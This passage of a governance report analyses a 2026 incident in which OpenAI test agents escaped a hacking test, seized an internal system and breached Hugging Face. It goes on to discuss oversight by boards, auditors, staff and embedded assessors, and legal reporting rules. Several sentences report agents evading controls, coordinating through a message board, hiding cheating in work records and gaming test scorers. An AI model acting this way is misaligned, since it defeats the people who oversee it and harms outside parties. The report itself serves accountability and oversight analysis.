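Cross-team ownership will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part in a response. On 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a security incident. A specialist in how models behave might have asked why the agents took control of the service, not only how they did it.

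Clear decision rights will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to those affected and approve a restart. They would have identified who was responsible for the decision of 7 July.

These changes are sensible, but OpenAI described most of them as work still to do and did not publish who would hold which right. The ownership plan lists teams that must attend, but this does not make any one person accountable, and a response involving five teams could end like Larkfield's meeting of eleven people.

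OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more concrete. It makes pausing the default unless an alert proves false, whereas in June the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. The responders to the 27 June alert knew it was genuine but misjudged how much it mattered. Under the new rule they would have been expected to pause, but only if the alert had been classed as one of the most severe. Whoever sets the severity levels will therefore, in effect, decide which tests get interrupted.

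OpenAI is also working on tools to find and halt tests across the company, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. The slow response to the escape of 20 September suggests that the people or the tools were not yet fast enough.

### What METR and Redwood Research examined

Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI. They independently investigated what the agents did but not what the staff did, although people often describe their report as an independent investigation of the incident.

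Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

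OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the warning in late May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security compromise went, or how good OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were.

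In this report, nobody outside OpenAI has checked the company's account of the advice on 27 June or the restart on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task.

METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They stand by their findings, but admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. These disclosures make the report easier to trust on the questions it covers, but they are also a reason to want someone with a legal right of access to examine the rest.

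The review did have an internal forum in Bovens's sense. OpenAI told reporters that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI has not published any answer the committee may have received about who approved the restart.

### A new kind of event or ordinary mismanagement

OpenAI attributes the slow response partly to the novelty of what happened. According to the technical report, agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and recognising them may take several kinds of expert. The company calls the case an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events.

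Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), writing on behalf of a project at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), interpret the same facts differently in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. (This Nguyen is not the lead author of *No One to Blame*.) They describe a 64-day sequence of conventional operational failures, from the first warning on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. They argue that OpenAI's managers set the goals and the safeguards, and should answer for the results. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents helps the company by making the incident seem unforeseeable. Several government investigations are under way, and the group wants them to begin with management's decisions instead of the models' behaviour.

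OpenAI's explanation fits the events of late May best, when a research team might understandably have treated an agent leaving notes for other agents as a curiosity. The explanation is weaker by 27 June, because an ordinary security tool had raised an ordinary alert. It hardly accounts for the response to 5 July. Unauthorised administrator control of an internal system is a familiar kind of security incident, whether a person or an AI obtains it, and OpenAI had a cybersecurity plan for such events. Novelty can explain why nobody connected the three warnings, but not why tests resumed within two days of such a serious compromise.

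The Princeton group overstates its case in places. Its timeline lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted those between 8 and 13 July, so the on-call staff had far less information than the timeline suggests. The timeline also describes the June alert as "overridden", although responders investigated it and traced its source before reaching the wrong conclusion. Some of the agents' methods exploited flaws that nobody had known about, so better management might have shortened the incident without preventing every escape.

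Still, the Princeton reading is more useful for assigning accountability. By Thompson's standard for excusing ignorance, an organisation that had seen the same behaviour twice could hardly claim to be surprised by the third sign. It would be unfair to blame only the on-call staff. They gave bad advice, but apparently had no rule to guide them, and the people who could have written one were more senior. OpenAI's own remedies support this view, because all four changes to its response plan concern people and authority. The company has since dismissed three researchers who, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, had raised alarms about its internal processes.

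### Why SB 53 did not cover the breach

OpenAI disclosed the incident by choice. California had a law on reporting AI safety incidents, but the state considered the breach below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

As signed, SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
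- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

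Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. The agents got round OpenAI's controls during a hacking test that was not designed to bring out deception, and some tried to disguise cheating in the records of their own work. But they were mostly trying to fool the software that scored the test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even if a court counted this as deceiving the developer, it would have to find that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

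Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that with such a high threshold "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". New York's RAISE Act has a similar threshold. Alex Bores, who sponsored it, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

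On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, the law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Developers would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get round the company's internal controls.

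The monitoring duty would address one of the main failures of July. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the breach of Hugging Face but does not clearly cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 5 July, which was the last good opportunity to prevent the breach.

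A broader rule could require developers to report confidentially whenever a model breaks out of a test environment or takes control of an internal system, even if no one outside the company is harmed. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about the compromise it found on 5 July, although a 15-day limit would have been too long to help Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and the anonymous OpenAI employee described such events as familiar, so the Office of Emergency Services could expect regular reports. It would need staff who could tell which reports were urgent, and someone with the authority to call the company and ask why the test was still running.

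## How boards, auditors, staff and outside assessors can challenge those in charge

A company's board, internal auditors, staff and any outside assessors it lets in can ask why a test is still running without waiting for a state official to do so. They differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can stop, and the company can remove some of them fairly easily.

| Check | What it sees | Whom it tells | What it can stop | Who can remove or weaken it |
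|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Information it demands from the company | The OpenAI Foundation's board | A release | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Briefings and Risk Reports | The directors it elects | Nothing directly | A large majority of shareholders |
| Internal auditors | Any team's files, if the board backs them | The board | Nothing | The board, or in weaker versions the chief executive |
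| Staff | Their own work and their colleagues' | Managers, and sometimes the authorities | Only what their job allows | Their managers |
| Outside assessors | What the company agrees to show them | The public, after redactions | Nothing | The company |

### Boards

Much of the power of OpenAI's committee comes from conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a public mission as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan once OpenAI had accepted their conditions.

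Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had to remain a committee of the Foundation. It can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's release thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings. When deciding safety or security questions, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

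These strong powers suit a launch better than an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The committee could probably have ordered OpenAI to monitor the model involved, if someone had told its members that nobody was doing so. Independence is another weak point. At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all the Foundation's directors, though not the committee's chair, also sat on the board of the business and had approved the company's plans in that role.

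Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever changed a decision, though a veto used in secret can still protect the public. Zico Kolter, its chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays to a release, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted one. OpenAI has not identified who ordered its training pauses in 2026, so the committee may have been involved.

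An OpenAI board has unmistakably used its power only once, in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He was back within days. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats at that time. The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it, so the dispute was not about a particular model. But it shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives it little power if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

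Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts through the directors it elects. The trustees hold no shares in the company, and under the design Anthropic described in 2023, they would eventually elect a majority of the board. If they thought the chief executive was ignoring sound objections, they could elect directors willing to replace him, but that would take far longer than a launch. Requesting an outside review of a Risk Report is quicker, but it doesn't stop a launch.

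The 2023 design also allows a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable for an untried institution. But shareholders are the people most likely to lose money when the trustees object. There is no well-known case of the trust or the board reversing a decision about a model.

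### Internal audit

Directors meet a few times a year and depend on executives for most of what they know. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors working for the board could find risk management that doesn't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Much of this work is dull, which is partly why nobody else does it. At Larkfield, the invented company with the medicines model, an auditor might ask the on-call engineer to switch off Tern's answers in a drill and find that she thinks she needs permission. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked for a list of every running copy of a research model. Compiling that list in June would probably have exposed the gaps that slowed the shutdown in July.

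Schuett accepts three objections to internal audit. Auditors create friction because engineers must stop work to answer them. Senior managers can capture the audit team, for instance by influencing its budget or its members' careers. The benefits also depend on whether auditors can recognise bad practices, which is difficult in a field where few people know how to test for the risks.

The last objection is the most serious, but it applies more to some checks than to others. An auditor may be unable to judge whether a test for deception is any good, but can still find out whether anyone ran it, who read the result, and whether the company fixed what it had promised to fix. Most of the failures in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach were of the kind that these simpler checks look for. Capture is easier to reduce, by giving only the board the power to appoint, pay and dismiss the head of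 audit.

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 published safety frameworks 0% for involving internal auditors. The other five contained at least something on the subject. No public record shows an internal auditor changing a decision about an AI model, but auditors write for directors, so it might have happened without a public record.

### Staff

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor or director does. For example, a team saw an OpenAI agent breaking its rules in May 2026, nearly two months before Hugging Face knew. Employees also have the most to lose by objecting, so how well they can challenge those in charge depends on who receives their warnings and how they are treated afterwards.

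Under Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reports go to the officer who runs the policy. The May 2025 version let staff report anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also made the officer responsible for updating the board on substantial cases and general trends. Sending reports to the officer is convenient, because the officer knows the policy best and can correct a small mistake the same day. But a report that a test was too weak may well be a criticism of the officer's own approval, and the officer would decide whether the case was substantial enough to tell the board about. There are separate routes to another executive and to a board member, but they help only if the employee realises that the officer is part of the problem.

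An internal auditor could receive the reports instead and pass a copy to the officer. The officer could still fix mistakes quickly but would no longer control what the board learned.

As signed in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report anonymously, to update them monthly on any investigation, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it.

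The law also bans retaliation, but only against employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not protect a salesperson who discovers a problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for developers or that it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The ban covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside safety groups.

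An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to punishing someone for a warning, and the person has usually broken some other rule.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. The two sides disagree about why. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak had worked closely on the response to the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was one of OpenAI's investigators, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation.

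Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the company gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, but did not give details or put it in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access because the IT department had failed to remove permissions she once needed for her work. All three thought the stated reasons were pretexts.

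CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* also reports that, according to OpenAI, the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. The company told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the same memo, the leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who had urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with their counterparts elsewhere.

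Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview on 23 October. They said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*).

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain an incident to outsiders will constantly handle sensitive information, and may break a rule while doing that job well. A company has to enforce such rules because a leaked training method could be worth a lot to a competitor. But when a rule is vague and many people bend it, managers can choose whom to punish. OpenAI could have made its case more convincing, without publishing any secrets, by giving each researcher a written list of the alleged violations.

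The researchers might struggle to use SB 53 because it does not protect disclosures to METR. They would have to point to a warning they gave inside OpenAI, or to the authorities, that met the law's test of danger or illegality.

The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging colleagues from speaking up. This could be true even if OpenAI is right about the violations, because the colleagues can't see the evidence either. In an earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by KFGO. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". A company could reduce suspicion of retaliation by requiring someone outside the management line, such as the head of audit, to review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety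 concern. That person would see the evidence and could tell the board whether it supported the stated reason.

Staff have changed decisions most visibly when objecting was part of their job. For example, safety staff produced the two poor results that preceded the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Objections outside official duties have a weaker record of changing decisions. In the months before OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside assessors, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. These protests probably added to the pressure on the two companies, but so did the breach, and we can't separate their effects.

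### METR at Anthropic

For years, outside assessors mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The danger may also lie in the company's procedures, which an assessor can see only from inside the company. For example, its monitors may not cover every use of a model.

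Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outsiders "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

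The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three.

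Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its broad conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

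METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which an outsider without access to the private text could not have done. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but it left out uncertainty that an executive would want to know about when deciding whether the company needed stronger safeguards.

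In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic does not seem to have reversed any decision as a result. The findings had more effect outside the company, where they prompted calls for new regulation.

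Before the team's arrival became public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on Anthropic's permission. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

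METR contradicted Anthropic on the threshold, which is some evidence against the charge that the two are too close, though friendly assessors can disagree about details and still miss a large problem. Gyges's point about permission is stronger. METR's authority comes from Anthropic, which can withdraw it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for asking awkward questions, because their authority comes from the law.

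### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then announced a more limited programme on 16 November. OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a particular subject.

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch faults such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements.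 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than a check on the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. It covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but doesn't otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about internal-only models. That exception is large because an unreleased model did the most damage over the preceding summer.

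Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Redactions may cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Suppose an Apollo assessor learned over lunch who had advised on 27 June that the hacking test could continue. The only record of that advice is probably in people's memories and in messages on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The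 assessor could therefore know who gave the advice but be unable to publish it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out, fairly, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a manager ignored a warning. Such a finding needs no technical fix, and the company may just prefer to announce it in its own way.

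Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR instead. Most of the assessors' work has barely begun, so it is too early to know whether they will change any of OpenAI's decisions.

Under the most promising of its terms, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, directly if necessary, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This matters because the committee can stop a release, which Transluce cannot, but otherwise relies on what the company tells it. Together they could be a much stronger check than either is alone, particularly if the committee had to answer Transluce in writing on each serious finding. Transluce's published terms do not mention any such duty.

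## What regulators require companies to assign

Companies chose most of the arrangements described so far and can change them, but governments have begun to require some by law. The rules usually require a company to describe how it divides its safety duties but let it choose the division. Few require it to name the person accountable for a risk.

| What the rule demands | Examples | What a regulator can learn |
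|---|---|---|
| A described structure | Article 17 of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | How the company claims to divide the work |
| A named role | China's Cybersecurity Law, the first version of the RAISE Act | Who holds a particular duty |
| Independence and resources for a role | The EU's Code of Practice | Whether that person could do the job |
| A legal entity or local representative | South Korea's AI law, the RAISE Act from 2027 | Which company to contact |

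A company can satisfy one kind of rule but not another. Larkfield, for example, might publish an organization chart but leave the post of chief risk officer vacant, or fill the post but give the officer no staff.

### A described structure

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. The last of its 13 required elements, in point (m), is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other 12. Those include testing, data management, risk management, record-keeping, incident reporting, dealings with the authorities, and the post-market monitoring required by Article 72.

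If Tern counts as high-risk, Larkfield's four-row responsibility matrix would also need to cover who checks the training data, who keeps the technical records and who replies to regulators to satisfy Article 17. It would also have to include managers above the product manager, because the article expressly covers management. A smaller provider can have a simpler system, but it still needs the framework.

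Point (m) requires Larkfield to write down who is responsible for what, but does not mention powers. Larkfield could therefore make its head of monitoring responsible for shutdowns without giving her access to the switch, and still appear to meet the wording. The Act is stricter with deployers, such as the pharmacy chain that uses Tern. Article 26 requires them to assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

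Article 17 does not apply yet. The 2026 amendments came into force on 27 July and postponed most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, including those in Article 17, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 17 will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. If the monitoring duty already applies to some of those products, their makers must monitor them for two years before the Act requires a written record of who is in charge of the monitoring.

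In the United States, the most detailed duties come from the states. The governance rules in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As signed in September 2025, the law requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's one line on governance, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not have to identify who makes that decision.

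A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Fining companies for breaking rules they write themselves gives them a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises its chief risk officer will sign every release breaks its framework if it launches once without the signature, but a developer that promises review by "appropriate functions" can hardly break its framework at all. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored before SB 53 took effect were already almost this vague, and the law does little to make them more exact.

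The law puts some limits on how vague a framework can be. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a framework that does not comply with the law, and a court might find an empty description insufficient. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so it can't drop a specific commitment without disclosing it. These limits do more to protect a developer's existing commitments than to encourage new ones.

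New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's wording on internal governance. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT. The pharmacy chain would therefore have no duties under it, and neither would Larkfield if it had bought Tern's base model from a bigger laboratory.

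Federal law may eventually override both states' laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards the California and New York laws as prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the decision rests with the courts and Congress. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive federal bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

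### What the voluntary standards add

The main US federal text on roles, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in January 2023. It recommends that an organisation document its roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, train the people in those roles, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also recommends assessments by people who did not build the system.

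One of its recommendations is that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use, and make sure the people concerned understand that responsibility. This is more practical than anything in Article 17(1)(m) or SB 53's line on governance. Nobody had done this at Larkfield, so the on-call engineer waited all weekend.

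ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities, including those for making sure that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on how well it works. An annex adds controls for defining AI roles, letting staff report concerns, and dividing responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. It must also carry out internal audits and choose auditors who can be impartial.

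The standard includes authorities, which addresses the gap in point (m), and an auditor could reasonably ask whether Larkfield's head of monitoring has access to the switch. But a certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular model is safe. It also doesn't prove compliance with Article 17, because an organisation largely sets its own objectives under the standard.

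OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists both texts among the standards that inform the company's approach, which is a weaker commitment than promising to follow them.

### A named role

New York's original RAISE Act required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it. The final version seems to omit the requirement, since two law firms' summaries of it don't include it.

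Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but the duty to designate senior personnel was one of its more specific provisions. The general phrase about internal governance practices is a poor substitute. With a named compliance officer, regulators would have known whom to question first, though the role might not have changed much else. The bill did not require that person to have any power over a release, so a company could have given the job to a lawyer who saw each model a week before launch.

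The state could still bring the requirement back. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules. The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to designate a chief information security officer. That officer and the company's highest-ranking executive must both sign a yearly statement on compliance. The new office could try a similar rule for AI developers, though developers might argue that the rule exceeded the office's powers.

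China's requirement to name a responsible person is older but narrower. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators, which include most companies that offer AI online, to designate someone responsible for network security. That person protects systems and data. Larkfield could give the role to its head of IT, but that would not make the head of IT responsible for what Tern tells people about painkillers.

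The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is more exact. Article 15 requires a manufacturer to have at least one qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance. The job includes making sure the company checks each device before release, monitors it afterwards and reports serious incidents. The company may not put that person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. If Tern counted as a medical device, Larkfield would need to appoint someone on these terms. Managers could treat safety as that person's problem, so the role works best alongside an executive who is accountable for the risk.

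### Independence and resources

The EU's Code of Practice calls for both of these people and two more. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, and from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls.

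Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define responsibilities for risk "across all levels of the organisation". It lists five levels: the board or another independent body, the top executives, the operational teams, any internal auditors and any external ones. It then sets out four responsibilities to distribute among them. The last column of this table gives the nearest match in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

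| Role | What it involves | Posts the Code suggests | Nearest match at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk or audit committee of the board | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of Research, Head of Product | No post named |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | Chief Risk Officer | The Safety Advisory Group |
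| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit | Legal and compliance reviews, with no audit post named |

Apart from oversight, these roles are the owners, advisers and auditors of the three lines model. The Code gives ownership to the executives who run research or product development, because their work creates the risk. They delegate parts of that ownership to the managers of particular products or research areas. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not run research or product development.

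The Code presumes that a signatory has met the requirement to define responsibilities if it creates these posts and they suit the risks from its models. A signatory can use a different arrangement, but it must be ready to show that the arrangement covers the same responsibilities. Smaller companies can make one director responsible for oversight, and their boards can assess the process without a head of audit.

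Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to fit into this scheme. The post sounds like a support and monitoring role, but if Jared Kaplan still holds it and is also responsible for research as chief science officer, he can't fill the support role as the Code describes it. He could be a risk owner, but Anthropic would then need another executive to monitor him.

Under the Code, management must oversee resources that include information and computing power, which organisation charts don't usually show. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, the leaders of its response lacked information more than authority. Testers also need computing power to run their tests. If the head of research can give their share to a training run, they depend on the person whose work they are checking. The Code sets no minimum for any of these resources, so a regulator would have to argue about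 what was appropriate for a particular model.

Finally, signatories must promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission gives seven examples of what this looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
- Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage recklessness.
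- Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

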